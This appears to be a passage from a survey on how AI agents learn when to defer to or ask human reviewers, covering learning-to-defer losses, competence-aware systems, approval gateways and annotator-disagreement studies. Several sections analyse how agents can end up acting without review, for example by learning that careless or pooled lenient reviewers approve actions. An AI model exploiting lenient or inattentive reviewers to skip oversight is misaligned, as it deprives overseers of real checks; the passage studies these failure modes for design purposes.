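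An expert supplies an answer, whereas a reviewer can only allow or block one. The accuracy rule can therefore mislead in the running example. If asking is free, the rule would send the agent to B, whose verdicts are right slightly more often, although asking A earns far more points. Comparing expected losses instead of error rates fixes this. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, choose the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fee. They also let the system choose what extra information to buy for the expert, since the same information may correct one expert's mistake and add little to another's answer. Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment suggests that giving some reviewers extra information could even do harm.

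### What a consistent surrogate loss guarantees

Older methods let a classifier abstain from hard cases without accounting for who would handle them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the modern version, in which the decision to defer depends on how good the expert is at the particular case.

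The system has to learn these probabilities from examples. Ideally, training would minimise the number of wrong answers, plus any penalty for asking. But training works by small adjustments, which usually change no decision, so the count rarely shows which adjustments help. Developers therefore minimise a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also leads to the best achievable decisions. Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and training the system to choose among all of them.

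Montreuil and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without consistency. Expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The system should use expert 1 without the information. One natural-looking surrogate scores each expert as twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The system therefore picks expert 2, because the score includes the cost of using expert 1 with the information, an option the system would never have used. More data can't correct this mistake.

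In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extended consistent surrogates to several experts. Their two methods also estimate each expert's chance of being right on a given case. In theory, only one of the methods lets errors in these estimates spread between experts, but both have drawbacks in practice. The authors also proposed a way to choose a group of experts to consult instead of just one.

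The guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent any decision rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) consider the case where the developer has chosen a limited family of models. If some model in the family incurs no loss and the family meets a mild condition, minimising their new surrogates finds a model that also incurs no loss. They report that earlier surrogates for several experts, including that of Verma and colleagues, don't guarantee this.

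Consistency concerns where training ends up, but training can still go badly on the way. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that divide one total among the system's possible answers and its experts. If a developer adds a copy of an expert, every other share shrinks. The best choice stays the same, but the estimates no longer match the real probabilities, and training gives extra weight to cases that several experts get right. One earlier fix rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right and lowers the others' scores. A specialist who is right about a few rare cases can then permanently lose out to a generalist who started with a slightly higher score. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues instead estimate each expert's reliability separately, which preserved the rare specialists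 in simulations.

### Experts who change, and experts with queues

Learning-to-defer methods usually learn from a fixed set of examples with known answers and a fixed group of experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to come and go, and their reliability to drift as they tire. After each case, the system finds out only whether the answer or expert it chose was right, so it must sometimes try other options at random to discover whether a neglected expert is better. Under the paper's assumptions, the average loss from this learning shrinks towards zero over time.

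Experts also have limited time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) combines learning what each agent is good at with a long-run limit on each agent's workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue, so each question sent to the experts may delay the next. In the experiments, a language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question.

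If experts replied at once, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence was below 75%. But the experts cleared a question in only 35% of rounds, which lowers the threshold to 69% or less under Saketos and colleagues' formula. The threshold falls further as the queue grows.

The system learns the right answer only when it defers, so if it relies on the model too early, it stops deferring and gets no feedback that could reveal the mistake. An agent promoted to the unsupervised level by mistake has the same problem. Saketos and colleagues guard against relying on the model too early by using a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy until enough reviews have come back. On a set of medical exam questions, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. A system that took the share of matching answers as the probability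 of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best learning method.

### Choosing whom to learn from

In learning to defer, the system asks an expert to get a particular case right. A system can also ask to learn what people want, and the best person to ask may then be different.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study this choice. They note that developers of several well-known language models treated all feedback as coming from one teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. In their own model, a teacher compares two options and picks the better one with probability

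1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference in value between the options and β is the teacher's reliability. A teacher with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β is almost always right.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a less reliable teacher is sometimes more useful. A perfect teacher always picks the better option, so the learner finds out which is better but not by how much. A teacher with a β of 1 picks it 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 95% of the time when the gap is 3, so the learner can infer the size of the gap from how often the teacher errs. This works only because the teacher errs more often when the gap is smaller. C's refusals in the running example are random, so the learner could infer nothing about the gap from them.

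Freedman and colleagues' agent chooses at each step whether to act, without seeing how valuable the result was, or to ask a particular teacher, which reduces its reward. It plans several steps ahead and asks only when the answer might change what it does. They tested it on 20 simulated problems in which a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors: one who chooses at random, one who is barely better and one who is almost always right. The agent earned more reward than systems that collected feedback for a fixed period and then stopped learning. When it could decide when to ask but the professor was picked at random, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

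In a second simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests, ranging from a cheap symptom survey to an accurate laboratory test, and the agent had to find the better of two vaccines. A system that vaccinated people at random scored slightly higher on average because it paid for no tests, but it never found out which vaccine worked better. Likewise, an agent can look efficient because it skips review.

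Reliability, like severity, is hard to measure in absolute terms. Suppose two teachers repeatedly compare the same pair of options, and one picks the better option 95% of the time and the other 62%. The first is about six times as reliable, but the learner can't calculate either teacher's β without knowing the difference in value between the options. The unit of reliability is therefore undefined, whereas the Rasch model leaves the zero point undefined.

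Freedman and colleagues assume that all the teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. An agent that mistook a teacher's different values for unreliability would consult that teacher less and less. They warn of a related danger, that biased estimates of reliability could lead a system to neglect whole groups of people. Their agent chooses teachers for what it can learn from them, which is very different from choosing a reviewer to get approval.

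### An approval is not a true answer

Learning to defer relies on true answers to judge both the system and its experts. Dang and colleagues write that "expert reliability can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth". Saketos and colleagues meet this requirement by assuming that their experts are always right.

An approval log has no separate record of the true answers. If a developer uses the reviewers' verdicts as the true answers, every reviewer is right by definition, so P(own answer is right) becomes the probability of approval and P(best expert is right) becomes 100%. If the penalty for asking is 10 percentage points, the agent acts alone whenever its estimated probability of approval is at least 90%.

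| Reviewer available | Approval rate | What the agent learns to do | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | Ask | Ask |
| B | 94.4% | Act alone | Leave the job to a human |
| C | 97% | Act alone | Leave the job to a human |

The last column comes from the original three-reviewer example. The agent learns to ask the reviewer who checks carefully and to act alone where the reviewers are careless. A consistent surrogate wouldn't help, because it would lead the agent to the decisions that are best by the wrong standard, and more data would only make the agent more certain of those decisions.

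Trusted answers for a sample of actions would let a developer apply the rule as intended. The results of past actions might also work if they didn't have selective labels, meaning that results are observed only for the actions that were taken.

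## Simulated agents that learn their autonomy from approvals

Researchers have built several agents that learn how much autonomy to use from reviewers' approvals, refusals and overrides, without trusted answers to check those responses against. The agents learn how a reviewer tends to respond, then pick the level of autonomy that works best given those responses. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations. One advantage of simulations is that the researchers know which level the agent should choose, because they write the simulated reviewer's rules.

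### How a competence-aware system plans

The most detailed design is the competence-aware system, which Basich and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) develops it further. The paper's main example is a self-driving car stuck behind a parked truck. The car must use the oncoming lane to get past, but the truck blocks its view of the traffic there. The car can wait, edge out to see better, or go.

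The car plans with three models. The domain model describes the road, giving the cost of every action a and the probability T(s, a, s′) that the action takes the car from state s to state s′. The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy, the cost of using each, and which of them the car may use for each action in each state. Some restrictions are permanent, such as a law against autonomous driving in school zones, but the reviewer can later lift those that are tentative. The feedback model gives the probability λ of each signal from the reviewer (approval, refusal, override or silence), the cost to the reviewer of helping, and the probability τ of each state the reviewer might steer the car into after taking over.

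At each step the car chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. The level determines what can happen next.

| Level of autonomy | Probability that the next state is s′ |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | τ(s′) |
| Verified | λ(approve) × T(s′), plus λ(refuse) if s′ is the current state |
| Supervised | λ(silence) × T(s′) + λ(override) × τ(s′) |
| Unsupervised | T(s′) |

In the 2022 version, a reviewer who happens to be watching can also override the car at the unsupervised level. The state includes the level the car last used, because a reviewer who was already supervising may understand what the car is doing and be less likely to step in.

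The agent's operating competence is then

χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, a, l),

where q is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l and planning as well as possible from there, given the reviewer's true response probabilities. The best level needn't be the highest one that the reviewer allows. A reviewer who distrusts the car may intervene so often at a high level that a lower one costs less overall. Basich and colleagues chose this definition partly to avoid setting an arbitrary pass mark on a performance score.

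The car learns λ and τ from experience, but not T. Basich and colleagues assume that the designers have already supplied a sufficiently accurate T for every situation in which the reviewer lets the car act alone. Task competence is therefore an input, and the car uses approvals to learn about its reviewer, not about how well it drives.

It can be useful to separate predicting an override from judging whether an action is safe. Suppose the driver feels pressured by traffic queuing behind the car, and takes over whenever this happens while the car is waiting behind the truck. The car can learn to expect this override without concluding that waiting is unsafe.

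But the formula for verified autonomy also has a drawback. It multiplies the chance of approval by T, the ordinary chance of each outcome, so in the model an approved action is no more likely to go well than one the agent takes without asking in the same state. This is harmless if the state includes everything that separates good actions from bad ones, but otherwise the agent can't recognize the value of a reviewer who can tell them apart.

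Suppose that in the running example all the agent's actions look alike to it, and it knows that 80% of them are good. Acting alone is worth −0.2 points. By this formula, asking A is worth 0.61 × (−0.2) − 0.1, or about −0.22. The true value is 0.45, because nearly everything A approves is good. An agent using this formula would therefore leave every job to a human, even with A available.

### Moving up a level only with permission

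An agent can't know how a reviewer will respond at a level of autonomy it has never used, so it has to try new levels, which may be dangerous. Basich and colleagues handle this with gated exploration. The agent occasionally picks a level next to those it already uses, favouring those that look less burdensome. If it isn't yet allowed to use that level, it asks the reviewer for permission. For example, a car that has learned that its reviewer rarely overrides it in daylight, with clear views and little traffic, might ask to pass obstacles unsupervised in those conditions.

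The agent needs permission for each new level of autonomy, so if the reviewer would accept all the levels it starts with, it never uses one that the reviewer wouldn't allow. Basich and colleagues call this level-safety. It guarantees the reviewer's consent, but not that the agent will avoid harm. With a reviewer like C, who approves almost everything, almost every level would count as "safe".

They also prove that the agent eventually uses the best level for every state and action, under these conditions:

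- there is one reviewer, whose response probabilities don't change;
- the agent keeps encountering every combination of state and action;
- the agent can reach the best level from its starting levels in single steps, each of which the reviewer would allow;
- the agent stops exploring and uses the best level it knows once more feedback has almost no value.

The proof relies on the law of large numbers. With enough signals, the estimated response probabilities approach the true ones, and the agent can then calculate the best level. Slips only slow this down. The result also holds if a reviewer's opinions change while getting to know the agent, as long as they eventually settle.

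In the first simulation, a car drove around a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. Three simulated reviewers gave the intended response 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, and a fourth began at 60% and improved by 10 points with each trip. With all four reviewers, the car reached the best level of autonomy in every state it could get to. It needed about twice as many signals with the 80% reviewer as with the more consistent ones, while the improving reviewer did about as well as a consistently good one. The car also learned routes that avoided the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads meant it would need more help. In a second simulation, of the parked truck, the car needed slightly more than 100 overrides to reach the best level in every state it could get to.

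However, the simulated rule for granting permission was very simple. In the Amherst simulation, the car could move to unsupervised driving when the likelihood of an override was below 15%, or below 5% for the parked truck. At intersections, every manoeuvre succeeded and unsupervised driving required no effort from the reviewer, so without the 15% limit the car would always have driven unsupervised there. But a reviewer who isn't watching rarely overrides anything, so the car would easily have met the limit with one. The simulated reviewers made random errors but never stopped paying attention, so the experiments can't show how the system would cope with an inattentive reviewer.

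### When a reviewer looks inconsistent

A reviewer who approves half of a set of identical-looking requests may be careless, or may be responding to something the agent doesn't record, like the heavy doors in the earlier example. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a way to look for the missing fact.

A simulated robot delivers packages on a university campus and has to use crosswalks. At first its planning model includes only the traffic at each crosswalk, but the reviewer also considers visibility and the number of pedestrians. The robot may therefore get approval at a crosswalk one day and a refusal the next, in conditions that its model represents as identical. The robot has information about visibility, the type of street and the time of day, but the designers left these out of the planning model because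 each added feature multiplies the number of states.

The robot finds missing features in four steps:

1. It looks for a state and action for which it can't predict any signal with confidence.
2. It checks that slips are an unlikely explanation. If a reviewer slips 5% of the time, for example, the chance of exactly four slips in eight requests is about 1 in 2,800. Four approvals and four refusals therefore suggest that a feature is missing.
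3. It shortlists unused features, retrains its predictions with each candidate on 75% of the data, and tests them on the rest.
4. It adds the best candidate if the predictions are clearly better with it than without it.

This requires no extra work from the reviewer. If the agent has access to every feature the reviewer uses and keeps getting feedback on every state and action, it will eventually have no unpredictable states left.

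The simulated reviewer gave the intended response 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The researchers added decoy features to make the task harder. In one building the colour of a door always matched its size, and the type of street matched the visibility with one exception. Over 200 trips, the robot added the four features that mattered: visibility, time of day, the size of doors, and whether they could be pushed open. The time of day stood in for the number of pedestrians, which the robot couldn't measure.

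By the end, the robot used the best level in roughly 100% of all states, and in over 90% of those it had visited. A robot without the method stayed at about 93% of all states. That figure overstates its performance, because most states contained no obstacle and the robot was already allowed to act alone in them. The total number of signals it needed from the reviewer kept growing at a constant rate, while the total for the robot with the method had begun to level off.

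The researchers also tried the method on a small physical robot that wasn't allowed to open pull doors. It first took the shortest route and had to ask for help at a pull door. On the next route it avoided that door but tried another pull door, because it hadn't yet learned whether the problem was that particular door or all pull doors. Finally it took a longer route with only push doors.

An agent that can't find the missing feature may also give up too much autonomy. Basich and colleagues tested this in the parked-truck simulation with three invented reviewers: one cautious in bad weather, one worried about holding up the traffic behind, and one in a rush. Without the method, the car learned to leave much of the driving to the human, even in conditions where the reviewer would have let it drive. Reviewers send no signals when the human is driving, so the car had no way to discover that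 it could have kept more control.

Some evidence suggests that designers do miss features that matter to real people. Basich and colleagues correlated two safety drivers' overrides of a prototype self-driving car with the 11 features in the car's model. Only two of the 66 correlations were stronger than 0.4. The drivers also differed. For one type of override, the correlation with the first feature was −0.15 for one driver and 0.26 for the other. Basich and colleagues call the analysis preliminary but conclude that no single feedback model will suit everyone.

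Having several reviewers can produce the same apparent inconsistency. If A refuses to let the robot cross and B approves, a robot that assumes it has one reviewer will find the approvals unpredictable and start looking for a missing feature. If the log includes the reviewer's name, the robot could find that approval depends on it. Otherwise, it may use a feature that correlates with the reviewer. If B works nights, for example, the robot may mistake B's leniency for an effect of the time of day and infer that crossing is acceptable after dark.

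### Telling the agent who is reviewing

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) drops the assumption of a single, unchanging reviewer. The agent's state includes which reviewer is on duty, each reviewer's condition (such as busy, tired or on a bad connection), and circumstances such as the weather. The agent learns how reviewers respond in each case. It also models how their conditions change, so it can plan to reach a difficult spot when the right reviewer is likely to be free.

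In the example, a robot has two possible destinations. One is worth 100 points but lies beyond icy ground next to water, and the other is worth 10. Half the time, the reviewer on duty is an expert who can steer the robot across the ice. Otherwise it is an apprentice who, like the robot, would probably steer it into the water. When the expert is on duty, the contextual system heads for the larger reward by the route that needs the least help. It heads for the smaller reward when the apprentice is on duty.

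The older system can't distinguish between the two reviewers, so it treats them as one person who gets across the ice about half the time. That estimate is accurate as an average but wrong for each reviewer. It leads the system to always choose the smaller reward, which is the best choice with the apprentice but wastes the expert's skill.

In the first experiment, a simulated drone had to photograph four places. It could take each picture itself or ask a human to take it, and a human had to check the results. The contextual system learned to use the best level of autonomy for 100% of decisions, and the older system for 78%. Mahmud and colleagues also compared the systems' rewards when each already knew its true operating competence. The table of those rewards therefore measures planning rather than learning.

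| System | Reward from the task | Cost of human help | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older competence-aware system | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Best of the other methods | 228 | 52 | 175 |
| Contextual system | 213 | 24 | 188 |

The older system earned more from the photographs but used six times as much human help, because it had no information about when the human was busy.

The drone had one reviewer, who was sometimes available, sometimes partly available and sometimes busy. The experiment shows that it helps to know when a person is free, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who judge the same action differently.

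The other experiment, with a delivery vehicle, did have two reviewers. The local one had a stable connection but was sometimes busy, while the remote one was always available but had an unreliable connection and gave consistent answers at most 80% of the time. When the time of day and weather stayed the same, the older system still reached the best level for all its decisions, though more slowly. When they varied, its share of decisions at the best level fluctuated and fell as low as 70%, while the contextual system again reached 100%. So in this task, the older system could find the right levels despite mixing up the two reviewers, but not when conditions also varied.

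The contextual system is told who is reviewing and what condition they are in, so it doesn't have to infer either. Mahmud and colleagues consider this reasonable for a team that supports a fleet of vehicles. Names, workloads and connection quality are easy to record, but whether a reviewer is still reading the requests is much harder to measure. The same proof of convergence applies, provided the agent sees enough of every reviewer in every condition, which can require a lot of data. With three reviewers who may each be fresh or tired, there are eight combinations of conditions and three people who could be on duty, so every situation has 24 versions.

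Even with all this information, the system learns only how each reviewer responds. It could learn that C rarely refuses, but not whether C's approvals are correct.

Another approach relies less on the reviewer's attention. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan (2025) train a gating agent to decide when a human should take over, so the human doesn't have to watch all the time. After each request for a takeover, the human says whether the request was justified and whether the latest stretch of human control went better than the previous one. The main agent receives a penalty for whatever it did just before each request and learns to avoid situations that lead to one. It doesn't imitate the human, who may drive badly.

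Students with little or no driving simulator experience trained the agents, with random delays added to the controls. In later tests on new roads, the agent completed 40% of its drives, compared with 19% for the next best method. The students were involved in 40% of the training steps instead of all of them. But the method assumes that people judge accurately afterwards, even if they react poorly in the moment. If they thought too many calls were justified, the method would penalize the main agent for driving safely. Xue and colleagues considered only one human and one agent.

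### Learning when to allow, ask or block

Software agents can learn from approvals without a model of their whole environment. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, describes a gateway that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It considers the tool, its arguments, the target and the context, which together make up x, and estimates

P(approve) = Φ(f(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and f(x) is a hidden score that Ou calls the reviewer's risk tolerance. As in the Rasch model, a high score may mean that the action is safe or that the reviewer is lenient, and approvals alone can't separate the two.

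The gateway estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new case from similar ones and measures how uncertain the prediction is. Cases count as similar if the action, the context and the time are all similar. If a reviewer lets the agent write to the source folder, the estimate for writing to the test folder also goes up. If a reviewer refuses to let it delete a database table, the estimate for emptying one goes down.

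When the prediction has mean μ and variance σ², the estimated probability of approval is approximately

Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

With μ = 1.5 and no uncertainty, this probability is 93%. With σ = 2, it falls to 75%. The gateway allows an action if the probability is above a high threshold, blocks it if it is below a low one, and asks the reviewer if it is in between. The gateway therefore normally asks the reviewer about an unfamiliar tool.

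Ou tested the gateway with a simulated reviewer and an agent with 18 tools, in six runs of 1,500 decisions each. The reviewer became more willing to approve actions as its trust grew, then suddenly lost that trust halfway through each run. In the validation phase, which followed a learning phase of 560 decisions, the gateway decided 68% of actions by itself and was right on 97.3% of them. A simpler system that learned about each tool separately decided every action by itself, but was right only 69% of the time. On one kind of file write that the gateway had never asked about, it was right 98.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the simpler system.

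In the 940 decisions after the learning phase, the gateway asked the reviewer 508 times and made nearly half of the decisions without asking. It asked much more often during the learning phase. A decision counted as right if it agreed with the simulated reviewer, so if that reviewer had approved harmful actions, the gateway would have scored just as well for allowing them.

Contrary to Ou's expectation, the gateway did slightly worse when it asked about the most uncertain cases (76.5% of decisions right) than when it asked the same number of questions at random (78.4%). The difference is small and varied between runs, but random questions also did slightly better when the reviewer's trust never changed. Ou's explanation is that once the gateway is confident about some kind of action, it stops asking about it and doesn't detect when the reviewer changes their mind, whereas random questions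 occasionally return to those actions. This is a good argument for continuing to review a few actions that an agent is already allowed to take alone.

The gateway also gives recent verdicts more weight, which Ou compares to agents earning trust over time. But a tired reviewer who has stopped reading the requests may also approve more and more of them, and the gateway would respond in the same way. Weber and Taneja give three reasons why an agent's quality scores may fall: the human's methods have changed, the agent has got worse, or the criteria have shifted. Each cause needs a different response, but Weber and Taneja don't explain how to identify the cause. A gateway that receives only approvals and refusals has even less information for doing so.

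### Pooling a lenient and a strict reviewer

Ou's gateway assumes a single reviewer. Suppose a company connects it to two reviewers without recording which one answered each request. For one kind of change to a shared configuration file, the lenient reviewer approves 95% of requests and the strict one approves 30%. The gateway allows an action when the estimated probability of approval is above 85%, a threshold chosen for this example.

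| Share of requests that the lenient reviewer answers | Pooled approval rate | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | Asks |
| 75% | 78.8% | Asks |
| 85% | 85.3% | Allows |
| 90% | 88.5% | Allows |

With equal shares, the gateway keeps requesting approval no matter how much data it collects. Its uncertainty about the next verdict is justified, but only because it has no information about which reviewer will give it.

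When the lenient reviewer answers 90% of the requests and the strict one answers 10%, the gateway lets the agent make the change alone, even though the strict reviewer would refuse 70% of these requests. The change is no safer than before, and neither reviewer has become more lenient. A holiday or a new shift pattern could be enough to cause this, especially since the gateway gives more weight to recent verdicts. Once the gateway stops asking for approval, the strict reviewer's refusals stop appearing in the record.

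The company could fix the pooling by adding the reviewer's name to the gateway's inputs or by keeping a separate model for each reviewer. Shukla and colleagues' *Hedwig* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a coding agent uses a developer's decisions to learn when to check in. The agent adapts to each developer's tolerance for risk but keeps hard constraints separate from what it learns. Adapting to each developer makes sense when developers work on their own projects and can decide how much risk to take.

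With a separate model for each reviewer, the agent would make the change to the shared file without asking when the lenient reviewer is on duty, and ask first when the strict one is. That may be what the company wants if the reviewers disagree because each is responsible for a different part of the file. But if the strict reviewer refuses because another team's software depends on the file, the change is just as harmful on the lenient reviewer's shift.

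## Annotation studies: when disagreement carries information

A log of approvals and refusals can't show whether the strict reviewer knows something about the shared file or is simply strict. Researchers who build machine learning datasets have a similar problem, because the annotators they pay to label texts or images often disagree. They usually keep the majority's label and discard the rest. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a single true answer, when people may genuinely disagree or several answers may be plausible.

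Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowd workers how two medical terms in a sentence were related. Every worker chose "treats" when the sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about another sentence, which said that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. They disagreed because this sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease, so their disagreement showed that the sentence was vague.

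Disagreement can also reveal a careless worker. Aroyo and Welty set the vaguest sentences aside, then flag a worker who keeps disagreeing with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. This works with a crowd but would be risky with three reviewers, because the only one who knows that a door is heavy would look exactly like a careless worker. Other studies suggest three better tests: whether the same person repeats the verdict, whether the split remains when more people judge the case, and whether anyone can predict the split.

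### Does the same person repeat the verdict?

If reviewers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, slips could explain all of their disagreement. Suppose two reviewers slip equally often and independently, and each disagrees with their own earlier verdict on a share s of repeated requests. If they disagree with each other on a share D, the share on which they really want different things is

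(D − s) / (1 − 2s).

With D at 30% and s at 10%, this comes to 25%, so most of the disagreement is real.

*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) describes such a test, in which annotators scored the same photographs again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, compared with 0.67 between different annotators, so inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Their agreement with each other was low, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.37 (as with kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet when they rated the same pair again, nobody changed their rating by more than one point.

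Annotators sometimes agree with each other more than with their own earlier scores. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old scores. The first round had produced very little agreement. The annotators' standards were probably still settling, which is also likely for people who have just started to review an agent.

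Repeat tests take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can make annotators careless. A company could limit the burden by mixing a few old requests into the queue. Even then, repetition would reveal slips but not consistent errors.

### Does the split survive more reviewers?

A two-to-one split among three reviewers is weak evidence of real disagreement. If all three want the same verdict but each slips 10% of the time, they will split on 27% of actions. With 30 reviewers, slips alone would produce about 3 dissenters, compared with about 11 if a third of the reviewers really wanted the other verdict and everyone slipped at the same rate.

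Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, ran the most careful version of this test. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. The researchers removed unreliable raters and rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread to remove differences in general severity. This left 496 pairs with about 39 ratings each.

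For every pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is what a true answer plus random error would produce. The other could use several, one for each group of raters with a different answer. Then they checked which model better predicted the ten held-out ratings. A second group that was only an accident of the sample wouldn't help predict new ratings.

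About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second group, and the extra curves seldom made the predictions worse. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. But a single curve was enough for most pairs, so an agent shouldn't assume that every conflict is deep.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether disagreement comes from missing context, and found that it increased with more context, the opposite of what they expected. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 when they read a full paragraph first. Longer texts are more tiring, so some of the increase may be noise. But tiredness shouldn't sort people into distinct groups, and the evidence for such groups was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with words. A missing fact can explain why reviewers disagree, but giving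 them all more to read won't necessarily make them agree.

Few organisations can put 50 people on one request. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers to their sentences stabilised at 15 to 20 workers, but that is far more reviewers than most agents have. A developer with three reviewers can instead collect many requests of the same kind and see whether the reviewers keep splitting the same way.

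### Can anyone predict the split?

If a model can predict from a request alone that people will disagree about it, the disagreement isn't purely random. If it can also predict who will refuse, the disagreement is systematic.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) compared training on individual annotators' labels with training on majority labels. They used 27,665 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 annotators. Their network for individual labels has shared layers that read the post and a separate output for each annotator. They compared the majority of its 18 predictions with the majority of the real labels, and it achieved an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 59.5 out of 100. A network trained only on majority labels scored 57.3, so keeping the individual labels helped even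 with predicting the majority.

Eighteen entirely separate networks did worse, at 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one. With shared layers, a model can learn about the posts from everyone's labels and needs less data to learn each person's habits. An agent could use the same design for a reviewer who has answered few requests, but the benefit is limited. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, many of whom had contributed few labels, the shared network beat the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses this by grouping annotators who tend to agree.

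When the 18 predictions for a post varied widely, the real annotators also tended to disagree. A separate model trained to predict disagreement from the text alone did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47, so some posts reliably divide people regardless of who reads them.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) modelled 17,280 people who rated the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4. The model combines a comment's text with what it has learned about each rater and the rater's groups. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

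*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams had to predict each annotator's answer. The table compares the best entry with always guessing the most frequent label. Zero is a perfect score. The error measures differ between tasks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Annotators | Error when guessing the most frequent label | Error of the best entry |
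|---|---|---|---|
| Are two questions paraphrases? | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |
| How sarcastic is a reply? | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Is a reply ironic? | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |

The large gains came on the two tasks in which the same four people labelled the data and explained their answers. The best entries used those explanations, so an agent whose reviewers only click "approve" or "refuse" shouldn't expect to do as well. For irony, only one team clearly beat the simple guess. The systems built on large language models gained a lot from examples of an annotator's past answers and almost nothing from age, gender and other demographics. An agent has its reviewers' past verdicts to use as examples, and it shouldn't be guessing from their demographics anyway. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the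 results don't show how well a system would predict a new reviewer.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies why annotators disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better. In two datasets, annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs, and had strong preferences on both sides for 11% and 15% of pairs. The researchers examined samples of the disagreements by hand and often found more than one cause. The most common was how long the response should be, which played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

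Zhang and colleagues then tested reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. A reward model ought to give similar scores to two responses that divide people. Standard models scored such responses as far apart as pairs on which everyone agreed, even when trained on every annotator's answer. Using the gap between scores to detect strongly divided pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. The researchers' own models predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these models reached 0.58 to 0.65 at detecting divided pairs, and the best of them were as accurate as the standard models at predicting which response people preferred. The improvement is modest, but it shows that disagreement is partly predictable from the responses.

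Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a similar mismatch in an ordinary language classifier, which was sometimes confident when people were divided and unsure when they all agreed. An agent therefore can't use its own confidence to predict how much its reviewers will disagree.

### Disagreement about what agents do

Most of this research concerns text, but several recent studies asked people to judge the actions of AI agents. People agree well when they have precise rules. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators judged 216 records of agents at work against safety criteria written for each case and disagreed about only 6. For *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), three experts judged 24 permission requests on phones by the principle of least privilege, which allows an agent only the access its task requires. Any two experts agreed 96% of the time on whether to allow a request,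 but only 75% of the time when they used finer labels.

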